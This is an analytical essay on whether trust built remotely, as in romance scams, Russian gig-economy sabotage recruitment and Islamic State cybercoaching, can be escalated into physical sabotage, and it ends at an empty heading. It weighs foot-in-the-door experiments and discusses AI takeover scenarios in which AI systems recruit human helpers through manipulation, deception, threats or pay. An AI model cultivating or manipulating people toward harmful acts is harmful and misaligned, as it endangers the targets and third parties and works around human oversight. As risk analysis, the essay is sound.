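# Can Remote Emotional Trust Be Turned into Physical Sabotage?

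## Remote cultivation and the requests it leads to

Remote cultivation means building a target's trust over time through messages or calls, without meeting, in order to ask something of them later. Romance scammers do this to get money. Intelligence services also do it, sometimes hurriedly, to find people who will pass on information or carry out attacks.

Targets often hand over money, sometimes all they have. Far fewer reported cases involve a target knowingly damaging a building, vehicle or piece of infrastructure for someone they had never met. This may be because most people would refuse, or because hardly anyone asks them to. The difference matters to police and security services, and to people who worry that an AI system could one day cultivate humans to do physical work it cannot do itself.

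### Contact, trust, extraction

Romance-baiting is a scam in which an operator befriends or courts a target online and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of whom traffickers had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, and five victims. The paper divides the scam into three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker.

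In the Hook, operators make contact by sending messages in bulk, often pretending to have reached a wrong number. They use the first few conversations to learn a stranger's job, family, habits and finances. Early on, they drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep voicing doubts.

In the Line stage, the operator builds trust by writing every day for weeks or months, mirroring the target's interests and sharing an invented life story in which a talent for investing comes up only gradually. In the Sinker, or extraction, stage, a senior specialist takes over. The target puts a little money into a fraudulent platform, sees a gain and can often withdraw some of it. The investments then become larger and more urgent, and when the target tries to withdraw money, they face invented fees or a frozen account. This continues until the target runs out of money or breaks off contact. Losses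 often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Most of the work comes well before the request. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked only on the first two stages. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) divides the process into more stages, sorting messages by researcher Monica Whitty's seven-stage model. That model starts with the target's wish for an ideal partner and continues after the first loss, when the target makes further payments and scammers defraud the same person again.

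In the extraction stage, the target agrees to invest money on the advice of someone they trust and expects to profit. Because they trust that person, they believe the false claim that the payment is an investment. A cultivator who wants a target to burn something down has a harder job, because it is difficult to describe setting a fire as anything else.

### What a cultivator might ask for

The requests below run roughly in order of the harm they do to other people.

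| Request | What the target must believe | What the target risks | Can the target undo it? | Access or skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The investment, loan or emergency is real | Savings, debt | Seldom, though they can stop paying | Funds of their own |
| Information | The asker has a good reason to want it, or it is trivial | Little for personal details; job and liberty for secrets | No | None for personal details; a trusted post for secrets |
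| A harmless errand | The errand is what it seems | An hour or two, or far more if it serves a crime | Usually there is nothing to undo | Almost none |
| A minor offence | Nobody gets hurt, or a good reason excuses it | A fine, a criminal record, later blackmail | In part: they can make amends, but the cultivator still knows | Little |
| Property damage | Someone with authority has approved it, the owner deserves it, or the reward is worth it | Prison, injury | No | Presence at the place; often little skill |
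| An attack on critical equipment | As for property damage, and also that harm to strangers is acceptable or will not follow | A long sentence, injury or death | No, though others may repair it | Often inside access or technical knowledge |
| Killing | The victim's death is justified, or an order or reward outweighs it | Life in prison, or their own death | Never | A way to reach the victim |

The table does not rank requests by how much the target gives up. Someone who sends a correspondent $200,000 has given up more than someone who sprays paint on a wall at a correspondent's request, and may be very devoted, but has not shown any willingness to hurt a third party. Evidence that trust can ruin a person therefore does not straightforwardly show that it can lead them to carry out the requests in the lower half of the table.

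The errand is the least demanding request, but it comes third because it is the first that sends the target away from the screen to a particular place. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) asks citizens to report such tasks when they come from strangers. Its warning about the Russian security service, *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’*, lists delivering an unknown parcel, photographing a building and buying materials from a construction store. These tasks need not be crimes in themselves, but each can be part of one, and a recruiter can also use them to learn who turns up.

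A target balks by refusing, stalling on, abandoning or reporting a request after complying with earlier ones. When they can do so depends partly on how reversible the requested act is. A scam victim pays in instalments and can stop after any of them, while someone on the way to set a fire can turn back only until they light it. For the graver requests, most chances to balk therefore come during preparation.

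The need for access shrinks the pool of useful people. A scammer can target almost anyone who has savings and answers messages. A cultivator who needs a particular machine disabled may need one of a few dozen people, and cannot drop the sceptical ones and try the next thousand numbers.

### Affection, fear, pay and conviction

Four motives recur among people who do what a distant stranger asks: affection, fear of a supposed authority, pay and conviction. Targets moved by affection want to help or keep someone they love or like. Those moved by fear believe that an official has power over them and that disobedience will bring punishment. Those moved by conviction think the act serves a cause they already support or have come to support.

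Intelligence officers have their own list of motives for spying. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, gives the traditional list as money, ideology, compromise (meaning blackmail) and ego. It leaves out affection, although flattery of the ego comes close. Burkett thinks the list is too crude, and the case of Aldrich Ames shows why. Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to sell information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid the money and made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB's one concern was Ames's security, and that it could not protect him without knowing who might expose him. Money explains why Ames went to the embassy, but it doesn't fully explain why he then wrote down the names of people who might expose him.

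Russian services now use a similar mixture of romance and threats to recruit Ukrainians. According to the SSU, callers pose as Ukrainian law enforcement officers, threaten people with prosecution for supposed offences such as buying medicines from Russian websites, and push them to prepare arson and other attacks. The same callers use dating sites to collect personal data. They can then use what someone revealed while flirting to threaten them, and the person who gives in does so out of fear. The SSU adds that handlers sometimes use the same threats just to demand money for "evading" prison.

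Affection can also be used to manipulate the victim rather than the attacker, and such cases don't show that remote trust can lead someone to commit sabotage. In one assassination attempt that the SSU describes, a woman acting on Russian instructions used a fake account and a romance to lure the intended victim to the scene. Suspects in such cases face life imprisonment.

If a person burns a vehicle after a month of friendly messages and the promise of a large payment, the case is good evidence that pay can buy arson but weak evidence that friendship can produce it. Burkett notes that people forced into spying tend to be resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment, so CIA training discourages coercion. This suggests that coercion is a serious problem with an agent who must report for ten years, but a smaller one with a disposable agent, who is hired online for one or a few hostile tasks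 and whom the recruiter does not expect to keep or protect.

### Deliberate sabotage and unwitting acts

Deliberate sabotage is physical damage or disruption by someone who knows the act is harmful, whatever they believe about its purpose. Someone who sets fire to a car believing that their own country's security service ordered it commits deliberate sabotage, because they know the car will burn. An unwitting act is a harmful act by someone who does not know it is harmful, such as a courier carrying a sealed package without knowing what is in it.

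The second kind of deception is common enough to need watching for. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainians think their own security service is calling—it’s Russia recruiting saboteurs* (2026) describes forged summonses, with the signatures of senior officials, that persuade targets they are obeying their own government. These people know what they are doing but are mistaken about whom they serve. Their cases count as evidence on whether trust at a distance can overcome a person's reluctance to destroy things, unlike those of unwitting couriers, who had no reluctance to overcome.

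English criminal law makes a related distinction through the principle of the innocent agent, which Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* using an old case. A man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, who didn't know the apple was poisoned. Krook notes that a mistaken belief can sometimes protect the person who acts, but that wilful ignorance, a policy of not asking, may not.

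Money laundering shows how people who are deceived into helping with a crime can continue despite warning signs. A money mule moves funds on another person's behalf. *Money Mules*, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), distinguishes unwitting mules, who often believe they are helping a romantic partner or an employer, from witting mules, who ignore warning signs, and complicit mules, who know what they are part of. Witting mules generally start out unwitting. They may go on opening accounts after bank staff have warned them, which suggests that a bond or an income can persist after they have reason to suspect a crime. NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, observes that proving what a mule knew can be difficult. Claims of ignorance in sabotage cases call for the same caution, because defendants have a strong motive to make them.

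### Why an AI might need people

An AI takeover would mean one or more AI systems gaining irreversible control over human affairs. Such control depends on much that is physical, and there are still few robots that could stand in for people in general. Kitson (2026), in *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*, reports that 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use that year, compared with about 542,000 conventional industrial robots installed in 2024. Numbers are rising fast. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The two counts come from different organizations, and much of the recent growth is in shops, theme parks and other public places.

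People disagree about how long the shortage will last. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, debate when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty. They disagree less about an intermediate stage, in which an AI directs people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible in principle a decade or more before robots can replace those people, but doubts that humans would put up with it. Cotra suggests that a thousand such people might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions.

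So people willing to help an AI would matter for a time, perhaps a long time. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, including the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this help as easy to get, since an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or just ask. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise holds that an AI able to convince people to act for it could have great power regardless of its other constraints, but the evidence it gives is weak support for that claim. The evidence includes a well-known safety test in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out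 of websites, but a researcher had clicked the links, entered the text and nudged the model when it stalled.

Hiring people for errands no longer needs so much help. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post physical tasks for pay. One agent asked for someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi at a door in Barcelona, a request in the third row of the table. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, an AI agent won more trust and compliance than human partners did, but the final request was to install a harmless app, which is hardly further down the table. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists human helpers as only one of several channels to the physical world, alongside software interfaces, communication networks and organizations. Those other channels would remain even if people refused every request for sabotage.

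### The missing denominator

To estimate how likely people are to comply with a request, we need to know how many received it and how many complied. Arrests, trials and scandals reveal some of those who complied, but the number who were asked is almost always unknown. Suppose that police know of ten people who set fires for an online contact. If recruiters had asked twenty people, half complied; if they had asked twenty thousand, one in two thousand did, and the ten case files would not show which rate was correct.

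A rare partial count comes from Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025) cites more than 5,000 approaches reported through the SSU's chatbot, and more than 600 people detained over 18 months. The ratio of these figures would mean little, because nobody knows how many people deleted a message and told no one, or how many of those detained had ever appeared in a report. The approaches also range from a first message to a detailed demand, and refusing a first message is much easier than refusing after weeks of errands and payments.

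Even the count of attacks depends on the definition. The SSU recorded over 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2026, of which it and the police solved 249, and they prevented 84. Euromaidan Press' *Russia escalates recruitment of Ukrainians for terrorist attacks* (2026) counts only terrorist attacks since the start of the year and gives 31, with another 14 prevented. None of these figures includes people who refused, and the first also omits people who were never caught. Burkett's evidence on motives has the same weakness. It comes from a study of 104 American spies, all of whom had been caught, in which the share who cited money rose from 47 percent in the early decades to 74 percent among those exposed in the 1980s.

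Compliance rates are also skewed by selection. By the time a scammer asks for a large investment, doubtful and unresponsive targets have already dropped out, so a high compliance rate at that point would describe only those who remained. The lack of reported sabotage by romance-scam victims is also weaker evidence that they would refuse than it seems. The syndicates want money and earn nothing when a target damages a substation, so most of these victims have probably never been asked to do such a thing.

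## Three views of how far remote trust can be pushed

Few people cultivated online are known to have become saboteurs, and there are at least three possible explanations. One is that most people will not knowingly do serious harm for someone they have never met, however fond they are of that person. Another is that they would if someone led them to it gradually, but few cultivators have had a reason to try. Or perhaps anyone who wants a fire set can pay or mislead a stranger, so nobody spends months winning a target's devotion.

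Terrorism researchers developed much of the case for and against gradual cultivation around 2017, when members of Islamic State were coaching sympathizers abroad through messaging apps. The argument about paid strangers comes from research on Russian sabotage in Europe since 2022. Hardly any of these researchers had romance scams or AI in mind, so applying their arguments to either requires extra assumptions.

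### Sabotage as a different kind of request

The case for a real limit on remote cultivation runs as follows:

1. A scam victim pays because they expect to gain by it.
2. Someone who commits deliberate sabotage knows that the act does harm and that it may put them in prison. A lie about profits hides neither fact.
3. People in that position waver and make mistakes, so someone has to steady, train and supervise them.
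4. A handler who exists only as messages or a voice can do little of this.
5. So remote cultivation will seldom produce deliberate sabotage, and most attempts will fail.

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, made the best-developed case for the fourth premise in 2017. He argued that "cybercoaches" have little or no control over the people they coach, who are often naive, talkative, incapable or troubled. A coach abroad does not know the target site and cannot easily judge how committed or competent the recruit is without meeting them. The coach's practical advice is often bad. Contact also has to begin somewhere fairly public, before the two have an encrypted channel, which gives police a chance to pose as one of them. An undercover officer has an advantage over the coach because the officer can turn up in person.

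Mueller concedes that an order from an apparent authority may motivate some people. Most of the recruits in Mueller's cases had shown sympathy for Islamic State before a coach took them on, and several went as far as buying weapons. They lacked skill and discretion more than willingness. Mueller's argument therefore supports the claim that a distant handler has poor control, but it does little to show that people refuse to do harm. Someone who is fond of a correspondent and has no grievance against anybody would be much less willing at the outset than these recruits were, and Mueller's cases don't include such a person.

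Cold War intelligence services seem to have agreed that saboteurs need attention in person. KCSI's *A new era of Russian sabotage*, from an intelligence-studies centre at King's College London, describes Czech archives on a secret unit in Prague that planned a dozen sabotage attacks with the KGB. The unit meant to use agents its officers had carefully chosen and trained. Daniela Richterova, a historian who has worked in those archives, explains in Riskgaming's *How Russia is bringing the cost of global sabotage to zero* that this preparation took a very long time, partly because agents had to understand the place where they would operate. However, the King's College researchers have no evidence that Moscow or its allies carried out sabotage of this kind during the Cold War, so nobody can compare the trained agents' success rate with that of today's amateurs.

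More recent support comes from officials and analysts who watch Russia recruit through social media. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), Indrek Kannik, director of Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security, calls this "trash fishing" because so few attempts succeed. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's MI6, described the criminals Russia hires as unreliable and not very professional, which makes them fairly easy to catch.

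But Kannik adds that the costs are minimal too. A recruiter can therefore get as many fires as they want even if almost everyone refuses. If contacting one person costs *c* and a fraction *p* of those contacted carry out the act, each act costs the recruiter *c*/*p* on average, before any payment to the person who does it. For example, if one person in two thousand complies and each contact costs ten cents, an act costs $200.

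A low compliance rate protects much better when few people have the access the recruiter needs. If only fifty employees can reach a particular machine, and each independently has the same one-in-two-thousand chance of complying, the chance that at least one complies is about 2.5 percent. So if sabotage is a different kind of request, that should reassure the operator of a guarded control room more than the owner of a warehouse beside a public road.

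### Getting there by steps

People who think that a cultivator can lead a target to sabotage need not claim that anyone would burn down a building at the first time of asking. Their argument concerns what earlier requests do to a person:

1. Each request that a target grants changes how they see themselves. Someone who once ran an errand for a friend becomes someone who helps that friend.
2. It also gives them more to lose by stopping, such as the money already spent, the relationship, or a secret that the cultivator could expose.
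3. Keeping the relationship secret cuts them off from people who would advise them to end it.
4. The target therefore compares each new request with the last one, and no longer with the life they led before the first message.
5. A patient cultivator can keep the difference between one request and the next small enough for the target to accept.

If all five premises are true, even the gravest requests are within reach in principle, though some would take a long time.

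Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens, of George Washington University's Program on Extremism, came close to this position in 2017, when they called Islamic State's remote coaching a "game changer". They argued that encrypted apps let coaches build close, trusting relationships with people they had never met, and that recruits came to treat the coaches as leaders whose approval mattered. Coaches directed some plots, but more often they encouraged extreme beliefs, made introductions and suggested options. They also persuaded some people who had wanted to travel to join the group to plan attacks at home instead. This persuasion is the part of the account most relevant to cultivation, because the recruits agreed to something they had not first asked for. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens admit that the coaches' overall effect is hard to measure.

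In *ISIL's Virtual Planners*, Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017) explain how the influence might work by comparing the coaches with Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda preacher whose recorded sermons reached a huge audience but who could only hope that a listener would act. A coach who exchanges messages with a recruit all day can answer each doubt as it comes up. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman call the resulting bond "remote intimacy" and think it can reproduce the social pressures of a cell that meets in person, although they accept that those pressures are probably stronger face to face.

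They also partly answer the complaint that coaches lack local knowledge, noting that Islamic State assigned coaches to regions by nationality and language. They describe a recruit who balked at one kind of attack and whose coach then put her in touch with people preparing another, so a cultivator can learn from a refusal what to ask for next. They concede that people trained only through messages often lack the expertise to do what the handler wants.

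Mueller was replying to both of these accounts and discussed many of the same cases. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side measures. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens count plots in which a coach took part, while Mueller asks how much damage followed and how much the coach contributed to it. Coaches could be good at persuading people to attempt attacks but bad at helping them succeed. Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, describes Islamic State's Khorasan branch still directing attacks through online planners, though a group with few other ways to reach distant countries might do that even if the results were poor.

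The fifth premise is the most doubtful. A cultivator can divide preparation into small tasks, such as taking a photograph or carrying a bag, but the target must eventually do something that plainly hurts somebody, and it may be impossible to make that step small. Neither scams nor the Islamic State cases show that small steps can bring someone to hurt others. Scam victims are led towards their own ruin, and the Islamic State coaches' recruits had usually accepted the idea of violence before the coaching began.

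Some writers on AI risk also expect distant persuaders to find human help, although they rely less on gradual steps than on the number of ways an AI could get it. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could recruit allies through manipulation, deception or threats. They could also make sincere promises to treat helpers better once the AIs are in charge. Karnofsky does not assume that these systems are cleverer than people, only that there are a great many of them. If training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, the computing power used for training could run

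10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of the system's work, or about 300 million years. That is enough for roughly 300 million copies to work for a year. Karnofsky uses the figure to argue that AIs could come to rival humanity in numbers and resources, but it also bears on cultivation. An AI population of that size could do the slow work of making contact and building trust with an enormous number of targets at once.

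In the supplement to their book If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a chatbot model given to flattery. Many users demanded it back, even though the model had not been trying to gather supporters. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a capable AI could achieve if it did try. They also mention a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Both examples show how easily software can move people to act, but complaining to a company and going to a parade are small, harmless acts. The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that many users can become attached to a model, but it doesn't show whether attached users would damage anything.

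### Paying or misleading strangers

A third group of researchers would say the argument about devotion is irrelevant. *Russian Sabotage in the Gig-Economy Era*, by Richterova, Grossfeld and colleagues, compares the sabotage to casual work found through an app. According to the King's College summary, Russia turned to this model after Western countries expelled many of its intelligence officers, and messaging apps, online maps and cryptocurrency made it practical. Richterova told Riskgaming that recruits can bid for jobs much as Uber drivers do, and don't always learn what the jobs are for.

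Put as an argument, the view has four premises:

1. Many destructive acts require little beyond being in the right place.
2. Among the very large number of people a recruiter can reach online, some will do such things for money, and others will do them because they misunderstand the job.
3. Finding these people costs less than cultivating anyone.
4. The recruiter can put up with arrests and failures, since the agents are disposable.

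It follows that the lack of devoted saboteurs is poor evidence about what devotion could achieve. Recruiters may have had no use for it.

The evidence that recruiters skip cultivation is good. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* reports on a workshop that the British defence institute held in Warsaw with a Polish partner in November 2025. Some participants had contacted recruiters undercover. The recruiters asked for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, checked nothing, and then offered a list of tasks. OCCRP and its partner newsrooms had a reporter pose as a young Estonian looking for extra money. The recruiter was brisk and sometimes rude, brought up arson and murder in their first exchange, and offered payment after the job. None of the recruiters in these conversations tried to win the applicant's affection. But the reporter never intended to carry out an attack,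 so the exchange shows what recruiters ask for but not how many real applicants go through with it.

Information on motive comes mostly from people who did act. A former Polish intelligence officer told the RUSI workshop that money was the main driver in about 95 percent of recruitment cases in Poland, even though the sums are often only a few hundred euros and recruiters frequently fail to pay them. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, covers 172 people linked to Russian operations in Europe since February 2022 and also finds that money was the most important motive. Only 26 of them had a clear pro-Kremlin stance, and most of those 26 were also willing to take payment.

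The same data give some support to the argument from steps. Many recruits began with simple tasks for very small sums, then took on bigger tasks for more money, in some cases major arson or explosives attacks. Pay may persuade a recruit to accept the first job, while habit or fear of exposure may make later ones easier. ICCT's figures can't separate these influences, and the larger fees could also explain why recruits accepted larger jobs.

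Recruits can be misled about different things. A source in a German security agency told OCCRP that low-level agents often don't know whether they are working for organized criminals or a secret service, but they may still be committing deliberate sabotage. Other recruits know who hired them but are wrong about why the client wants the job done. The RUSI workshop also heard of Ukrainians who didn't know what their tasks really were, and some of those may have acted unwittingly. Only unwitting cases avoid the problem of reluctance, and they require a task that looks innocent, which arson seldom does.

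Many of these people may also not have been lone strangers. About 90 percent of those in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person. Friends helped to recruit many of the youngest, and refugees from Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine commonly heard from someone they had known before the war. Schuurman (2025), in *Russia’s disposable agents*, compiled a separate set of 145 such agents. The published version is titled *Russia’s low-level agents*, which suits its findings better, since Russia reused these people "quite frequently" and organized them in hierarchical networks. A recruit who sets out with a friend has someone to steady them, or to shame them if they turn back. The data are therefore strong evidence that money can buy sabotage in Europe, but weaker evidence that a stranger can buy it remotely from a person acting alone.

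### The points in dispute

The three views overlap considerably. Mueller accepts that some people will attack when a distant coach urges them to, and Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman accept that remote training is poor. The three views differ on five points.

1. *Whether small steps carry over to harm.* It is possible to believe that small favours lead to larger favours and still doubt that they lead to arson. The telling case would be someone with no earlier wish to hurt a third party who does so after a series of harmless requests, and who would have refused if the cultivator had asked at the outset.

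2. *Whether distance weakens control.* A handler may need to get someone to agree, to keep them from backing out at the scene and to make sure they do the job properly. Constant messages might be enough for the first of these tasks and useless for the last. Recruiters who pay only after the job have found a partial substitute for supervision, but a fee cannot teach an incompetent person what to do.

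3. *How many targets balk.* Kannik thinks that very few recruitment attempts succeed. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman think that continuous contact may recruit a larger share of people than recorded sermons do. Neither gives a rate. Indian intelligence officials believed that one Islamic State planner was in touch with more than 800 people in India, which is at least a number of contacts, but most of them may never have received a request to attack anything.

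4. *Whether AI changes this.* An AI could supply cheap and patient attention, and perhaps better local knowledge than a coach in Syria had, but it would still be at a distance. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a conversation in which a friend of the writer argued that societies, unlike software, notice new forms of manipulation and push back. The writer replied that an AI could pick a number of human proxies and help them take over a country. That reply avoids the problem of reluctance by choosing people who already want power. It leaves open how well an AI could persuade someone who wants no part in the plan.

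5. *Whether the acts obtained would suffice.* This depends on what they are for. Participants in the RUSI workshop stressed that even failed attacks spread fear and use up police time, so a state that wants to unsettle its neighbours can do well with incompetent recruits. Someone who needs a particular machine to stop gets much less from a failed attempt. An AI might not need sabotage at all. The allies in Karnofsky's scenario mainly rent servers and property on the AIs' behalf, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. In *Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast transcript, Yudkowsky expects plenty of cheerful volunteers but considers human hands so slow that an AI would want to replace them with faster machinery. If the help that matters looks like an ordinary lease or a routine laboratory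 job, people's reluctance to commit sabotage would offer little protection.

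## Experiments on small steps, sunk costs and orders from a distance

No experiment has tested whether months of online friendship can lead someone to set a fire, and no ethics committee would allow one. But since the 1960s, psychologists have tested parts of the process separately by making small requests before large ones, watching people put more money into failing projects, and telling volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The results bear on whether small steps lead to harmful acts and whether distance weakens control. They are less useful for understanding the role of affection, because the people making the requests were nearly always strangers.

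### A few questions about soap

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated the foot-in-the-door effect in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), showing that agreeing to a small request can make a person more likely to agree to a larger one. In their first experiment, a caller phoned women in Palo Alto, California, claimed to be from a consumers' group and asked eight questions about the soaps and other household products they used. Three days later the caller phoned again and asked whether five or six men could come to the house for two hours to go through the cupboards and list every product. Fifty-three percent of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22 percent of those who heard only the large request.

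Two other groups help explain the difference. Some women agreed to answer questions that the caller then never asked, and 33 percent of them later accepted the visit. Others only heard a description of the caller's group and its work, and 28 percent accepted. With 36 women in each group, chance could easily explain why these figures differ from 22 percent. Doing the small favour therefore probably mattered more than agreeing to it or getting used to the caller.

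This experiment took place entirely by telephone, between people who had never met, so distance does not prevent the effect. But the women only had to agree to the visit, and Freedman and Fraser never sent the men, so nobody knows how many women would have turned them away.

In the second experiment, researchers went from house to house and asked residents either to display a tiny sign or to sign a petition, for either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person asked to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17 percent of residents who had received no earlier visit agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had displayed the small sign about safe driving. In the other three groups, where the cause, the type of favour or both had changed, about 48 percent agreed.

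This is good support for the idea that small favours change how people see themselves, because even a petition about litter and scenery made residents more willing to help a different person with a different cause. However, the drop from 76 to 48 percent shows that much of the effect was lost just by moving from one approved cause to another, and moving from errands to arson is a much greater change.

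### How much a first favour adds

Later experiments gave weaker results. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Arthur Beaman and colleagues, 1983) pooled the research and found a small average effect. Nearly half the studies had found no effect or one in the wrong direction. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) reported that, even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving a small request first and agreeing to the large one was 0.17.

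A correlation of 0.17 is what a researcher would see if 41.5 percent of people agreed to the large request on its own and 58.5 percent agreed after the small one. The odds of agreeing, meaning the number who agree divided by the number who refuse, would then go from

0.415 / 0.585 ≈ 0.71 to 0.585 / 0.415 ≈ 1.41,

so a first favour roughly doubles them. Suppose that the same doubling applied to sabotage, and that one person in two thousand would comply without any preparation. After a first favour, one in a thousand would. A recruiter who can message anyone gets the same result by contacting twice as many people, which is probably easier than cultivating them. If only fifty people can reach the machine, the chance that at least one complies goes from about 2.5 percent to about 5 percent.

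A cultivator can make dozens of requests, but most of these experiments had two. The pooled studies can't show whether the gains would compound or run out after the first few favours.

They do help to show when the effect fails. Jerry Burger's review, *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure* (1999), proposes that the results are uneven because several processes operate at once, some of which reduce compliance. The effect tends to be stronger when people actually carry out the first request, and when someone tells them how helpful they are. It weakens or reverses when they learn that few others agree to such things. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied whether the larger request came at once or two days later, and whether the same person made it. Three of the four combinations increased compliance, but when the same person asked again immediately,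 people agreed less often than those who had heard only the large request. They may have felt they had done their share, a problem a cultivator can avoid by waiting.

Payment is more of an obstacle. Dillard and colleagues found that the effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive, and Burger's review also treats payment for the small favour as undermining it. Someone paid to answer questions can attribute their behaviour to the money rather than conclude that they are a helpful person. This makes foot-in-the-door a poor explanation for the disposable agents in ICCT's data, who moved from small paid tasks to larger ones. Someone who runs unpaid errands for an online partner is more like the people in Freedman and Fraser's experiments.

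The bigger difficulty is that nearly all the researchers' requests were undemanding and respectable, such as answering a survey, giving to charity or carrying an organ donor card. Dillard and colleagues concluded that the technique needs a prosocial topic to work. The meta-analyses therefore measure how one small good deed affects the chance of a slightly larger one, and give no estimate for requests to hurt somebody.

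Two field experiments in France come a little closer to sabotage, because they tested whether a small first request makes people more likely to help with a wrongful one. In Bordeaux, a man asked 74 pedestrians to hold a stepladder while he unscrewed a road sign to take home. He first asked about half of them to answer a few questions for an opinion poll. Of the 38 people asked to do the poll, 15 agreed to help with the theft, compared with 17 of the 36 who were not, so the poll did not raise compliance overall. Compliance rose from 37.5 to 71 percent among men but fell from 55 to 14 percent among women. In a bookshop, a twelve-year-old boy asked 160 adults to buy him a pornographic magazine. Asking them first to reach it down from a high shelf raised compliance from 6 to 21 percent, but the increase was clear only among men.

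These experiments show that a respectable first favour can make some people more willing to commit a petty offence and others less willing. The groups were small, and the researchers had not predicted the difference between men and women, so that difference may not hold up elsewhere. In both experiments, the requests were also made in person. Almost half the pedestrians who received no first request still agreed to help steal the sign. Many people will help with a minor offence if a stranger asks politely, so their agreement is a poor test of whether they would do something worse.

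### Helpful to whom?

The most popular explanation of the effect is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people often work out their own attitudes by looking at what they have done, much as they would judge somebody else. A woman who has answered a stranger's questions concludes that she is the sort of person who helps with surveys. Another explanation is that people dislike contradicting what they have already said or done, or dislike being seen to do so. Robert Cialdini and colleagues found support for this in 1995, when people who scored highly on a questionnaire about their preference for consistency were more susceptible to the foot-in-the-door technique.

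Both mechanisms could make a target more likely to comply or more likely to refuse. After running ten errands for an online friend, a woman might see herself as loyal to that friend, which would make refusing the eleventh inconsistent, or as a kind person, which would make burning down a stranger's garage inconsistent. A cultivator therefore needs the target to adopt a fairly specific self-image, and the experiments provide little evidence that anyone can choose which one a favour produces. Self-perception theory also predicts that more effortful first favours should have more effect, but Dillard and colleagues did not find this pattern and judged the theory seriously flawed.

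A related finding recently failed to replicate, which adds to the doubt. In induced-compliance experiments, people write an essay against their own opinion. Some are led to feel that they chose freely to write it, and others that they had little choice. According to cognitive dissonance theory, the contradiction between act and opinion is uncomfortable, especially for those who feel free, and they reduce the discomfort by moving their opinion towards the essay. If so, a person being cultivated could be drawn into an act and then acquire the beliefs that justify it.

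David Vaidis and colleagues tested the prediction in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), a reply to critics by members of the same team, reports that participants given a free choice about writing against their own view ended up with much the same opinions as those given little choice. Most of the earlier experiments it lists had fewer than thirty people in each condition, while the replication had more than a thousand. But in the replication, both the free-choice and low-choice groups ended up less opposed to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral.

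Critics pointed out that even participants in the low-choice group said they had felt moderately free, so the two groups may have been too alike for a difference to show. Sleegers and colleagues accept that this is a reason for caution, but reply that low-choice participants in nine earlier studies reported feeling even freer, and researchers still took those results as support for cognitive dissonance theory. Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the theory.

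The failed replication weakens the claim that an act changes a person's beliefs because they chose it freely. It is also a problem for self-perception theory, since Bem held that people learn little about themselves from what they do under pressure. It does not undermine the compliance rates in foot-in-the-door experiments, which measure agreement to requests and involve no essays. It also does not affect the practical reasons a target might find it hard to stop, such as the money they have spent or a secret the cultivator could reveal. Writing the essay did change opinions, and a simpler explanation may be that people who have to make a case for something partly persuade themselves.

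### More money into the same hole

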